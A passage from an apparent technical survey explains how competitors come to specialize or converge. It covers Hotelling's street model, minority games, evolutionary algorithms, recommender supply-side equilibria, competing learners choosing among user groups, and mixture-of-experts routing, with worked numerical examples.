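D'Aspremont and colleagues then changed one assumption, making the cost of carrying a product grow with the square of the distance. Stable prices now exist for every pair of locations, and each seller gains by moving away from the other. With both sellers in the middle, they undercut each other until the price is zero. At the quarter points the price is 0.50, and at the two ends it is 1. Distance protects each seller from the other's price cuts, which is worth more to the seller than the customers it loses by moving. Customers are worse off with the shops at the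 ends than in the middle, because they pay a higher price and their total carrying costs are the same.

Even this result needs some coordination, because both sellers might pick the same end. Bester, de Palma and colleagues (1991), in *The Missing Equilibria in Hotelling's Location Game*, point out that economists usually avoid this problem by assigning each seller to its own half of the street. They found that without this restriction there are infinitely many equilibria in which the sellers choose locations at random and may fail to separate.

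Hotelling's conclusion that two competitors will both move to the middle still holds where there are no prices, as with political parties. Two parties in the middle get half the votes each. If one moves to a point 30 percent of the way along the street, it keeps only the voters up to the 40 percent mark. So competitors on the same street can end up close together or far apart, depending on whether being close to a rival leads to a price war.

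### Winning by being in the minority

Physicists have studied a simpler game that rewards being different. In *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999), an odd number of simulated agents repeatedly choose between two rooms, and those in the less crowded room win. The rooms could stand for two routes home or for buying and selling a stock.

All the agents see the same record of which room won after each recent pattern of results, which gives them the same prediction. They differ only in *p*, their probability of following that prediction. An agent gains a point for each win and loses a point for each defeat. When its score falls below a limit (−4 in the main simulation), it gets a new *p* near the old one and its score returns to zero.

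A population of 101 agents split into one group that nearly always followed the prediction and another that nearly always did the opposite, whatever values of *p* the agents started with. Since neither room is better than the other, one might have expected the agents to spread out evenly or settle near *p* = 1/2. Agents also kept their strategies about twice as long as they would have if everyone had chosen rooms at random.

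The three-agent case shows why a cautious agent does badly. One agent always follows the prediction, one always opposes it, and the third tosses a coin. The first two are always in different rooms, so the third is always in the majority and loses every round. The other two each win half the time.

But whether the population splits depends on the payoffs. *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game* (Hod and Nakar, 2002) varied the ratio of the prize for winning to the fine for losing. With 10,001 agents and a ratio of 1, the population split as before. When the ratio was 0.971, making the fine only about 3 percent larger than the prize, the agents clustered around *p* = 1/2. At low ratios, they also filled the rooms less efficiently than if they had all tossed coins.

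Hod and Nakar interpreted this as confusion and indecision in hard times. Chen, Wang and Yuan (2003), in *Theory of Phase Transition in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, give a more mechanical explanation. When fines exceed prizes, agents lose points on average even if they win half their rounds, so they more often hit the score limit that makes them change strategy. With a limit of −4 and a prize-to-fine ratio of 0.971, an agent that wins half its rounds hits the limit after about 276 rounds on average. The frequent changes leave the two extreme groups unequal in size, and the larger group tends to lose. Agents at *p* = 1/2 avoid this because they are equally likely to side with either group.

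As in the three-agent game, cautious agents are at a disadvantage because their own choice helps to make their room the majority. One agent's choice matters more in a small population, and Chen and colleagues found that small populations therefore split even when fines exceed prizes. The population size at which clustering takes over grows roughly with the square of the loss an agent can absorb before changing strategy.

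Researchers dispute the size of the effect. Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo (2003), in *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, report that earlier simulations with unequal prizes and fines found no clustering. They also consider the clustering much weaker than the splitting when prizes exceed fines. Chen and colleagues agree that the rule for choosing a new *p* matters. Small adjustments favor a split because they disturb the balance between the groups less.

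### Copying the winner

In the minority game, copying winners can make a population less alike. *Evolutionary Minority Games* describes a version in which strategies that do better than average become more common, and the split between the two groups becomes stronger. A strategy that wins by being in the minority loses its advantage as it spreads, so the copying stops before the strategy takes over.

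Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidates, making altered copies of them and discarding the worst. Usually nothing in these algorithms stops the candidates from becoming alike. A common failure is premature convergence, in which the population fills up with near-copies of one candidate before the search has covered the alternatives.

*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) explains the problem using a simple test called TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of *n* zeros and ones, and its score is the number of zeros or the number of ones, whichever is larger. The two perfect solutions are all zeros and all ones. In each step, the algorithm copies a random string from the population and flips each digit of the copy with probability 1/*n*. The new string replaces the worst one in the population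 if it scores at least as well.

Strings start out on both sides, but one side, say the all-zeros side, reaches its peak first. Exact copies of that string then replace weaker strings, including those still climbing toward all ones. Once only copies remain, the only way to reach all ones is to flip every digit in a single step. For strings of 30 digits, the probability of this is about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴. By Sudholt's theorem, if the population is small relative to the length of the strings, the algorithm will almost certainly not find both peaks in any practical amount of time.

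Banning exact duplicates doesn't keep the population diverse, because strings that differ from the winner by one digit can take over instead. A method called deterministic crowding does better by letting each new string replace only its own parent. Each line of descent then climbs independently and is equally likely to reach either peak. With eight lines, the population ends up with strings on both peaks at least 99.2 percent of the time.

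Like Li's rule, deterministic crowding preserves differences that arise by chance but doesn't push candidates toward the less crowded side. In TwoMax, chance is enough to get lines onto both sides because the two are equally easy to climb. If one side were much easier, most lines would end up there.

Fitness sharing adds the missing pressure to differ by reducing a candidate's score when there are others like it. Suppose seven strings of 30 zeros each score 30, and one string with 20 ones scores 20. Under the ordinary rule, the string with 20 ones would be removed next because it scores lowest. With fitness sharing, the score of 30 is divided among the seven identical strings, giving about 4.3 each. The lone string then has the highest score, so the search continues on both sides. Sudholt reports that with three or more strings, the usual form of fitness sharing finds both peaks in an expected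 time proportional to the population size times *n* log *n*, but it can fail with only two.

This is the same arithmetic as in a congestion game, where learners in the same regime split that regime's value. But here the programmer imposes the split and must decide how similar two candidates have to be before they share.

### The cost of pleasing everyone

So far, a competitor's choice of position has affected only its customers or rewards. Whether competitors specialize can also depend on how hard it is to be good at several things at once. In a model of a platform such as Netflix or Spotify, *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) works out exactly how hard this must be before competitors specialize.

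In the model, a list of numbers describes each item, such as how much drama and how much comedy a film has, and a matching list describes each user's tastes. Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. The platform shows each user the item with the highest value to that user. A producer earns one unit for every user it wins and pays a cost to make its item.

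Each item's list can be drawn as an arrow whose direction is the item's genre and whose length is its quality. The production cost is the length raised to a power β (beta), so the cost rises steeply with quality when β is high.

Suppose one user likes only drama and another likes only comedy. For a mixed film to be worth as much to each of them as a pure drama is to the first, its arrow must be √2 times as long as the drama's, so it costs 2^(β/2) times as much to make. That is 1.41 times as much if β is 1, twice as much if β is 2, and four times as much if β is 4. The mixed film can win two users instead of one, so it is worth making as long as it costs no more than twice as much. This suggests a threshold of β = 2, which Jagadeesan and colleagues prove is correct.

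For two equally large groups of users whose tastes point in directions separated by an angle θ, and with length measured in the ordinary way, the threshold is

β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ).

The threshold is 2 when the tastes have nothing in common (θ = 90°), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°, and it grows without bound as the tastes become identical. Below the threshold, all producers make the same genre and differ only in quality. Above it, there is more than one genre in every symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all producers follow the same random strategy.

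A more general test works for any number of users. It uses all items whose arrows have length 1. Each item's list contains its value to each user, raised to the power β. Producers specialize if averaging the lists of several items can give a list whose numbers have a larger product than those in any single item's list. In the drama and comedy example, the best single item gives a product of 2^(−β), and an even mix of pure drama and pure comedy gives 1/4, which is larger when β is above 2.

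This condition doesn't depend on the number of producers, whereas Li's proposition requires more learners than regimes. Adding competitors can't make producers specialize if serving everyone is cheap enough.

The number of producers does affect what specialization looks like. With only two producers and β above 2 in the drama and comedy example, the most likely film is still an even mixture of the two genres, and only about 13 percent of films are within 15 degrees of pure drama or pure comedy. Under some technical conditions, every equilibrium with a finite number of producers has either one genre or infinitely many, so producers never divide cleanly into dramatists and comedians. That division appears only in the limit of infinitely many producers.

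The producers all follow the same random strategy, so they differ only when their random choices differ. This meets Jagadeesan and colleagues' definition of specialization, but it is weaker than one producer reliably making dramas and another reliably making comedies.

Specialization also makes competition less intense. If there is a single genre, producers spend so much on quality that their expected profit is zero. In the two-producer example, when β is above the threshold, each producer earns 1 − 2/β on average, or 0.50 when β is 4.

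Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold from MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films. Their estimates generally fell as they used more numbers to describe each user's tastes, since this makes users look more different from one another. The way a platform models its users might therefore influence how much producers specialize. But the dataset contains only ratings, so it can't show whether film producers respond as the model predicts.

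### Competing with the same AI tool

When people use the same AI tool, their work tends to become more alike. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, asks whether competition can counteract this when duplicated work loses value.

In Raghavan's model, each player uses an AI tool to produce one of many possible outputs. Each output has a fixed value, and a player's reward falls as more players produce the same thing. Players can make the tool's answers more or less varied, but they can't change the answers' order of likelihood. If the tool is more likely to suggest "salmon" than "snapper" as a fish beginning with S, changing the prompt won't reverse that. Raghavan admits this is a simplification.

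Suppose two players share a tool, and the two possible outputs are worth 3 and 2. A player alone would always choose the one worth 3. If both players do this, the duplicate adds nothing, so they split the value and get 1.50 each. Either could do better by sometimes choosing the other output. In equilibrium, each chooses the more valuable output 80 percent of the time, and together they produce 3.6 on average. If both must use the same strategy, the highest average total is 3.8, which they reach when each chooses the more valuable output 60 percent of the time. The players therefore lose relatively little by acting selfishly.

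Raghavan proves that, in general, the equilibrium becomes more diverse as the number of players or the penalty for duplicates increases, but it is never more diverse than the best strategy for the group. The best possible outcome is worth at most twice as much as any equilibrium.

But this diversity isn't specialization. In the two-player example, competition reduces each player's specialization index from 1 to 0.28, because a player that always produced one thing now produces two. The division of labor stays at zero because both players still have the same strategy. They can't divide the outputs completely while they share a tool, because neither can choose the output worth 2 more often than the one worth 3. To do so, one of them would need a tool with a different ranking.

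Raghavan tested these predictions with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and only unique answers score. Six small open language models played 25 combinations of letter and category, and a seventh model judged whether their answers were valid. Each player's strategy was its choice of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Raghavan drew 2,000 answers for each model, temperature and combination to calculate which temperatures would be stable with up to 15 players. Most of the tests changed the scoring so that players with the same answer split the point, because under the original rule the selfish strategy would also be the best overall.

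Where a stable temperature existed, it rose with the number of players and didn't exceed the best temperature for the group, as the theory predicts. The ranking of the models also changed with the number of players. For a single player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 percent, but with enough players Phi-3.5 earned more. Raising Llama's temperature mostly produced a greater variety of wrong answers, while Phi-3.5 could give a greater variety of right ones.

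When players could choose between Llama and Phi-3.5, a single player would pick Llama, but a clear majority in larger groups picked Phi-3.5. In every pair drawn from the six models, both models had some users once there were enough players. This is closer to a division of labor, since players with different models have different strengths.

Raghavan also checked whether users could get the same variety by rewording their prompts. Each model answered under 33 combinations of prompt and temperature, and some of the prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. A standard clustering method then grouped all the results by how similarly they ranked the answers, and the groups matched the six models exactly. Switching models changed the ranking more than changing the prompt did.

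Another test used four image generators to design app icons. A customer chose whichever icon was closest to a target image the producers couldn't see. The most accurate generator didn't take the whole market, and the icons became more varied as the number of producers increased.

These results are good evidence that the best model for one user may not be the best for many competing users. They are weaker evidence about how competitors learn, because none of the models changed during the tests. Raghavan calculated which choices would be stable, but not whether players would find them. The scoring also slightly exaggerates variety, because it counts "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers.

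### Conditions that push competitors apart or together

| Model | Competitors differ when | Competitors become alike when |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion game | Learners in a regime split its reward, and the regimes have similar values | One regime is so valuable that a small share of it is worth more than all of another |
| Two sellers on a street, from Hotelling and d'Aspremont and colleagues | Sellers compete on price, and carrying costs grow with the square of distance | Prices play no role and each customer goes to the closest seller |
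| Minority game, from Johnson and colleagues and Hod and Nakar | The prize is at least as large as the fine, or there are few agents | The fine is larger than the prize and there are many agents |
| Evolutionary algorithms, from Sudholt | Similar candidates share their score, or new candidates replace only their parents | Copies of the best candidate can replace any weaker one |
| Content producers, from Jagadeesan and colleagues | Users' tastes differ and pleasing all of them is expensive (β above the threshold) | Tastes are similar or pleasing everyone is cheap (β below the threshold) |
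| Users of AI tools, from Raghavan | Duplicates lose value and tools rank answers differently | Everyone uses the same tool, or duplicates keep their full value |

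## What happens when learners compete for users and their data?

The sellers and film producers in the models above choose what to offer, but a company that trains a model on its users' data can end up with a specialty without choosing one. People pick the service that works best for them, and the service learns from their data and gets better at serving people like them. People it serves badly go elsewhere, so it loses the data that would have helped it improve.

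Li's learners keep separate beliefs for each regime, but a typical machine-learning model uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its users. Adjusting these parameters to suit one group can make predictions worse for another.

### Four predictors and five hand postures

Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated this loop in *Competing AI*. Each predictor starts with a few random examples. In every round, a new user arrives, all the predictors make a prediction, and the user picks one predictor. Only that predictor receives the user's data, including the right answer, so the rule is again winner-take-all.

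Users are e^α times as likely to pick a given predictor that is right as one that is wrong, so α (alpha) measures how well informed they are. If only one of four predictors is right, a user picks it 25 percent of the time when α is 0, 71 percent when α is 2, and 99.9 percent when α is 8. Users need only some hint about which predictor is likely to be right, and don't have to know the answer themselves.

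The clearest result came when four small neural networks with the same design competed on Postures, a dataset of hand positions in five classes. When α was 0, all four were close to average on every class. When α was high, one network was best at "stop", one at "fist" and one at "fingers", while the fourth was split between "point" and "grab". Each did badly outside its specialty. In another test, eight networks competed on Adult Income, a dataset about individual people. As α rose, one network came to specialize in men and, eventually, another in women.

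The four networks differed at the start because each had its own three random examples. Each had therefore seen at most three of the five postures. As in Li's experiments, chance probably determined which network specialized in what, and feedback from users then enlarged these differences.

Ginart and colleagues also ran a control in which the winner of each round received data from a random user instead of the user who had picked it. This keeps the amount of data the same but removes the bias. Competing predictors were less accurate on the general population than predictors in the control, and the gap tended to grow with α. The gap was largest for an intermediate number of predictors, because when many predictors share a fixed number of users, each gets too little data to become very biased.

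With a rival, a predictor may never recover from a poor starting sample. Suppose one user in five is of a rare type, and two predictors start with five random examples each. Each predictor has a 33 percent chance of starting with no rare users. If its rival has seen one, perfectly informed rare users will always go to the rival, and the first predictor will be wrong about them forever. Without a rival, it would soon have received data from a rare user and learned. Ginart and colleagues use a case like this to prove that the average error of competing predictors can become any number of times larger than a single predictor's.

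Their other bounds are more modest. For linear regression with perfectly informed users, the worst-case error with *k* predictors is at least 2*k*/(*k* + 1) times that of a single predictor. This lower bound is a third higher than the single-predictor error when there are two predictors, and approaches double as more are added. If users are only slightly informed, the guaranteed increase is at most 0.014 percent, which is too small to show that the penalty matters.

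### Too few predictors or too many

Users may be better off even if each predictor gets worse on the general population, because they can pick one that suits them. In the Postures runs with nearest-neighbor predictors, which copy the answer of the most similar stored example, users got the most accurate predictions when there were 16 predictors.

Numbers that Ginart and colleagues use to illustrate one of their theorems help to explain the peak. Suppose one predictor with all the data is right 90 percent of the time, while two predictors with half the data each are right 85 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. If there are a great many predictors, each has learned almost nothing and is right 55 percent of the time. The accuracy that users experience is then:

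| How informed users are | One predictor | Two predictors | A great many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (α = 0) | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Somewhat (α = 1) | 90% | 91% | 77% |
| Very well (α = 8) | 90% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Uninformed users do best with one predictor, since splitting the data among several only makes predictions worse. Very well-informed users do best with as many as possible, because at least one predictor is almost always right. Users between these extremes gain from having some choice, but as predictors are added, the loss of data eventually outweighs that gain.

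In another version, 64 simulated users repeatedly chose among recommenders based on the quality of the recommendations they had received. Competition again made the recommenders worse for the general population, and users again did best with an intermediate number of recommenders.

### Why the market splits

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) proves a more general result. In its setting, several groups of users divide their time among learners. Each group shifts its time toward learners that serve it better, and each learner adjusts its model to reduce the average loss of its current users, with neither planning ahead.

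A group's average loss under a model is its risk. To get the total risk, multiply each group's risk under each learner by the group's share of the population and by the share of its time it spends with that learner, then add everything up:

total risk = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ aᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ),

where βᵢ is the size of group *i*, aᵢⱼ is the share of its time it spends with learner *j*, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is its risk under that learner's model.

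The total risk never rises. When groups move between learners, the models stay the same and each group reduces its own risk, so the total falls. When learners retrain, the users don't move and each learner reduces the average risk of its own users, so the total also falls. An individual learner's average risk can still rise, for example when a group that is hard to serve joins it.

Suppose each model is a single number, and a group's loss is the squared distance between that number and the group's ideal. Three groups of equal size have ideals of 0, 1 and 5, and two learners both start at 2, the average. The total risk is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or 4.67. No group has a reason to switch learners, because the models are identical.

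But if one learner slips to 1.9 and the other to 2.1, the groups at 0 and 1 prefer the first learner and the group at 5 prefers the second. After retraining on these users, the learners are at 0.5 and 5, and the total risk is only 0.17. (Sellers in Hotelling's model without prices would both settle at 1 instead, since leaving the middle group would cost them customers.)

| How the learners divide the groups | Their models | Total risk | Would any group switch? |
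|---|---|---|---|
| Both serve all three groups equally | 2 and 2 | 4.67 | Yes, as soon as the models differ |
| {0, 1} and {5} | 0.5 and 5 | 0.17 | No |
| {0} and {1, 5} | 0 and 3 | 2.67 | Yes, the group at 1 |
| {1} and {0, 5} | 1 and 2.5 | 4.17 | Yes, the group at 0 |

The split {0} and {1, 5} fails because the middle group has a loss of 4 with its own learner but would have a loss of only 1 with the other.

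Dean and colleagues prove that, with one exception, every stable outcome in such markets is segmented, meaning that each group uses a single learner. A learner may still serve several groups. In the stable split above, the learner at 0.5 serves two of the three groups equally, so its specialization index over the groups is only 0.37, even though the market is completely segmented.

The exception is a "balanced" outcome, in which a group divides its time among several learners. This can be stable only if those learners serve the group equally well and none could serve it better. Dean and colleagues call this condition fragile because an arbitrarily small change in the groups' needs can break it.

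### The proof and its link to clustering

The proof depends on how total risk changes when a group divides its time between learners. In the example, suppose the groups at 0 and 5 stay with different learners and the group at 1 chooses between them. If it spends all its time with the first learner, the total risk after retraining is 0.17. If it spends all its time with the second, the total risk is 2.67. The average of these is 1.42, but if the group spends half its time with each learner, the total risk is 1.89. Splitting its time is worse than the average of the two extremes because each learner must then fit two different groups.

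The same holds for any number of groups. If the models stay fixed, the total risk changes in a straight line as a group moves its time from one learner to another, so each set of models gives its own line. Retraining picks the set with the lowest risk at each division of time, so the risk after retraining follows whichever line is lowest at that point. The result is an arch with its low points at the ends, where each group gives all its time to one learner. The balanced exception occurs when the arch is flat.

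This process is closely related to *k*-means, a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters. *K*-means assigns each point to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. In Dean and colleagues' model, the groups are the points and the learners are the centers.

Like *k*-means, competing learners can get stuck in a bad arrangement. If the ideals are still 0, 1 and 5, but the first two groups each make up 45 percent of the population and the last only 10 percent, the split {0} and {1, 5} becomes stable. The second learner settles at 1.73, close enough to the middle group to keep it, and the small group has a loss of 10.7. The total risk is 1.31, almost six times the 0.23 of the best split. Dean and colleagues show that this gap can be arbitrarily large.

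They also simulated the process with California census data, having the learners predict how long people's commutes were. Six racial groups, ranging from 1.2 to 61 percent of the population, started out almost evenly divided among three learners and ended up segmented. The groups' choices of learner came from the model's rules, not from the census data.

### When one model suits everyone

Segmentation depends most on different groups needing different models. If one model is best for every group, both learners can adopt it, and competition no longer pushes them to divide the groups between them.

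Dean and colleagues give an example in which two groups both have an ideal of 0. Once both learners reach 0, any division of the users can last if groups don't switch between equally good learners. The learners might share both groups evenly, or one learner might have nearly all the users.

If a model could tell from a user's data which group the user belongs to, and predict 0, 1 or 5 accordingly, it would serve all three groups perfectly even if they wanted different things. A sufficiently capable model would therefore remove the reason for segmentation, so segmentation depends on how limited the models are as well as on how much users differ.

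The balanced outcome is unstable in theory, but the differences between groups that make it unstable may be too small to matter. If two groups have ideals of 0 and 0.01 and both learners choose 0.005, every user has a loss of 0.000025. The theorem implies that this arrangement is unstable, but users would gain almost nothing if the learners specialized. Real users might not notice the improvement, and the theorem doesn't cover users who switch only when the improvement exceeds some threshold.

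The theorem also assumes that each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl with no separate dips. This holds for linear regression but generally not for neural networks. The networks in Ginart and colleagues' experiments did specialize, so the effect isn't limited to convex problems, but there is no comparable proof for neural networks.

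### The overspecialization trap

Dean and colleagues judge a market by how well users do with the learners they have chosen. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates each learner by how well it would do for the whole population. It builds on *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (Su and Dean, 2024), in which users arrive one at a time and either pick the best model or choose at random. The chosen learner then adjusts its model slightly, and the others don't change.

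Narang and colleagues replace the random choice with loyalty. With probability τ, a user goes to a favorite platform regardless of quality. Otherwise, the user picks the model with the lowest loss. A learner that serves some people badly never sees their data, so it can't improve for them. Narang and colleagues call this the overspecialization trap.

Their Theorem 2 shows how bad the trap can be. If τ is at least one half, then for any two levels of risk, however far apart, there is a market in which some model would have a risk below the lower level for the whole population, yet one of the learners ends up with a risk above the higher one.

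The proof uses two groups and two learners. Suppose the small group has 1 percent of users and the large group has 99 percent. The right prediction is 9*x* for the small group and −*x* for the large one, where *x* is an input with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A model that predicts θ*x* then has an average squared error of (9 − θ)² on the small group and (−1 − θ)² on the large one.

The best single model for the whole population has θ = −0.9 and an average error of 0.99. But if each group prefers a different learner, the learners end up at θ = 9 and θ = −1. The learner at 9 has no error on its own users, but its average error on the whole population is 99, which is 100 times that of the best single model.

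This proof shows that bad markets can exist, not that loyalty usually produces them. It assumes that people who prefer the same platform also need the same predictions. If each learner's loyal users were a random sample of the population, their data would represent everyone.

The theorem is also weak evidence that competition causes specialization, because it still holds when τ is 1. In that case users ignore quality, so the learners aren't really competing, and they specialize because they start with different customers. When τ is below one half, quality matters more, but there may be several stable outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the learners reach.

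Each group in this example uses the learner that suits it, so everyone gets a perfect prediction and no user is trapped. The single model with the low average error would be terrible for the small group, with an error of 98. The trap harms the learner if the goal is to attract new users, and it would harm users if their own platform closed.

### Learning from rivals' predictions

A learner can escape the trap without attracting its rivals' users. Narang and colleagues propose that it collect inputs typical of the whole population, record what rival models predict for them, and train on these predictions alongside its own users' data. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as some AI companies do.

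The learner needs good predictions from its rivals, and Narang and colleagues describe four situations in which it can get them. The learner may know which rival is the market leader, or know a set of rivals that are mostly good. If most learners in the market are good, it can use the median of all their predictions. If it knows which platform each kind of user prefers, it can use that platform's prediction for that kind of user. The last method works even if every rival is a narrow specialist, because the learner combines their specialties.

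A number *p* sets how much weight the rivals' predictions get. With enough predictions and suitable settings, Narang and colleagues bound the last method's risk at *p* = 1 by 14 times the risk of the best single model. This guarantee is loose, but under Theorem 2, a learner without this help can do worse than the best single model by any factor.

The experiments tested the method on three datasets. Five learners predicted film ratings for 69,474 MovieLens users, five predicted whether 38,221 people in the Alabama census had a job, and nine judged whether Amazon reviews were positive. For MovieLens and the census, a clustering method grouped similar users and gave each group a favorite platform. For Amazon, each of the nine product categories had its own favorite platform.

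When learners did not use their rivals' predictions, some did very badly on the whole population, even when τ was only 0.3. In one set of runs, the worst census learner was right 47 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, compared with 79 percent for a model trained on everyone. The worst MovieLens learner had a mean squared error above 5.6, compared with about 2.95.

The next runs, with τ at 0.7, show how much one learner improved by training on rivals' predictions:

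| Source of predictions | Census accuracy, before and after | MovieLens error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The platform each user prefers | 60% → 78% | 6.2 → 3.5 |
| A known market leader | 55% → 75% | 5.1 → 3.1 |
| The median of all learners, most of them good | 52% → 77% | 4.7 → 3.1 |

On the Amazon data, learners also overspecialized and the method helped, but Narang and colleagues show those results only in graphs, without stating the accuracies. If the MovieLens ratings are on the usual five-star scale, even the model trained on everyone is typically off by about 1.7 stars, so none of these learners predicts ratings well.

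The learner needed few predictions. On the census data, its accuracy was about 68 percent with five of them, 78 percent with 50 and 79 percent with 100. When two learners used the method at once, one improved from 60 to 78 percent and the other from 66 to 79 percent. The method also worked when the learner sometimes consulted the wrong rival, and when small neural networks replaced the linear models.

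The census learner looked like a specialist but could become a generalist with 50 examples. It was the same kind of model before and after, so it had lacked data about other people, not capacity.

In the two-group example, however, capacity is the problem, because no value of θ suits both groups. Suppose the learner at 9 adopts the method with *p* = 1 and gets perfect predictions from the platform each user prefers. Distillation moves it to −0.80 and makes it more general, reducing its average error on the whole population from 99 to 1.0. But its error on its own users rises from 0 to 96, and they can't do better by switching, since the other learner's error on them is 100.

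Narang and colleagues recognize this tradeoff and suggest a smaller *p* for learners meant mainly to serve their existing users. They also collect the rivals' predictions only once, at the start. Training might become unstable if learners kept copying one another as they all changed, but the paper leaves that possibility to future work.

### Is segmentation good for users?

Segmentation generally helps the average user when people's needs differ, no single model can meet them all, and users can tell which model suits them. In the example with ideals of 0, 1 and 5, it cuts the total risk from 4.67 to 0.17. The benefit shrinks as individual models become able to serve everyone, and the drawbacks fall on particular people.

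Small groups can end up with a learner that mostly serves another group, as the group at 5 did when it made up 10 percent of the population. Adding learners usually helps, but not every group benefits. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and increased the number of learners from 2 to 50 by repeatedly splitting one learner in two. The total risk fell, but some groups became worse off along the way.

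This seems to contradict Ginart and colleagues' finding that there can be too many predictors. The results differ because Dean and colleagues assume each learner knows its users' average loss exactly, so dividing users among more learners never leaves any learner short of data. In a real market with limited data, the peak that Ginart and colleagues found is more plausible.

Users can also lose when competitors become more alike. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) found that giving competing providers better representations of the data can make predictions less accurate for users overall. The paper shows this mathematically and in simulations using CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset.

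Suppose three providers compete for users they can't tell apart, so each has to give everyone the same answer. Sixty percent of the users need answer A and 40 percent need answer B. If all three providers give A, each gets a third of the users. One of them can do better by switching to B, which attracts the 40 percent who need it. Well-informed users can then all find the right answer.

Now suppose better data lets the providers identify some of the users who need B, so that 70 percent of those who still look identical need A. A provider that gave B would attract only 30 percent of them, less than the third it would get if all three gave A, so all three give A. A single provider's accuracy on these users has risen from 60 to 70 percent, but the accuracy the users experience has fallen from 100 to 70 percent.

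*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations with COMPAS, a dataset about arrests. As more providers competed, linear models soon reached the highest level of user welfare, while more flexible models based on decision trees leveled off below their maximum. Less flexible models may therefore serve users better in some markets, even if each is less accurate on its own.

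## Do the parts of a single model specialize by competing?

The learners so far have been separate systems, each with its own rewards or users, but parts of a single neural network can compete in a similar way. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. Because most of the model's parameters go unused on any given input, even a very large model can run with a manageable amount of computation. This has made mixtures of experts the dominant design for large language models.

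The experts usually have the same design, and nobody assigns them specialties. But they aren't independent learners like Li's, because one training process adjusts the router and all the experts to reduce the same error.

### Cooperating and competing experts

When one network learns several tasks, training on one can interfere with learning another. To avoid this, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained several experts and a router together, so that each example would mainly change the expert responsible for it.

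Earlier systems had judged the experts by their blended answer. For answers that are single numbers, the error was

E = (d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ)²,

where d is the right answer, oᵢ is expert *i*'s answer, and pᵢ is the share the router gives that expert. The shares add up to 1. Each expert then has to correct whatever error the others leave, so the experts cooperate and many of them work on every example.

Jacobs and colleagues replaced this with

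E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ e^(−(d − oᵢ)²/2).

The exponential term is 1 when an expert is exactly right, and it shrinks quickly as the expert's answer gets worse. The error is therefore low if an expert that the router favors is right, however wrong the others are. Training pushes each expert's answer by

hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ e^(−(d − oᵢ)²/2) / Σⱼ pⱼ e^(−(d − oⱼ)²/2).

The weight hᵢ is the expert's share of the credit for this example. It is large if the expert already does better than the others.

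Suppose the right answer is 3, expert A answers 2, expert B answers 0, and the router gives each a share of one half. The exponential terms are 0.607 for A and 0.011 for B, so A gets 98.2 percent of the credit and B 1.8 percent. A is off by 1, so its push is 0.982 × 1, or about 0.98. B is off by 3, but its push is only 0.018 × 3, or about 0.05.

| What the error function measures | Push on A | Push on B |
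|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the blended answer | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the experts' separate squared errors | 1 | 3 |
| The function with credit shares | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The blended error pushes both experts up equally. If the router's shares don't change, A passes the right answer, 3, and stops at 4, while B stops at 2, so only their average is correct. The average of separate errors pushes each expert toward the right answer, but it changes the worse expert fastest. Jacobs and colleagues found that the version with credit shares worked better.

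With a step size of 0.1, one update under that version moves A from 2 to 2.10 and barely moves B. The router also learns to raise A's share for this input from 0.50 to 0.52. The next time the input appears, A gets 98.5 percent of the credit. Li's rule is the extreme case, in which the winner gets all the credit.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 75 speakers saying four vowels. Each expert could only draw a straight line between vowels, using two measured sound frequencies. At first, all the experts moved toward the same compromise line. Then small differences in their errors grew, and some experts concentrated on one pair of similar vowels and others on the other pair. The mixtures of experts identified 90 percent of new speakers' vowels correctly. Ordinary networks of similar size did equally well but needed about twice as many passes through the data.

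However, in every run, whether it had four experts or eight, all but two or three ended up with a share of almost zero. This did no harm because two or three lines were enough for the task.

### When a few experts take everything

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built language models with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of which processed each word. They observed that the router tended to settle on the same few experts, which wasted the rest. The chosen experts got more training and improved, so the router chose them even more. An expert that the router doesn't choose for a word produces no output and learns nothing from that word, so it falls further behind.

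To prevent this, Shazeer and colleagues added penalties to the training error. One adds up the shares that each expert receives over a batch of examples, and grows with the variation in those totals. Another does the same for the estimated number of examples each expert handles. With 256 experts and four chosen per word, the results were:

| Penalties | Perplexity | Load of the busiest expert, relative to the average |
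|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 17.8 times |
| Shares only | 35.6 | 1.47 times |
| Number of examples only | 35.7 | 1.15 times |
| Both | 35.6 | 1.14 times |

Without penalties, the busiest expert handled about 28 percent of the words, compared with 1.6 percent under an even split. The model did about as well as another model in the study that had only 32 experts and a perplexity of 39.7. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

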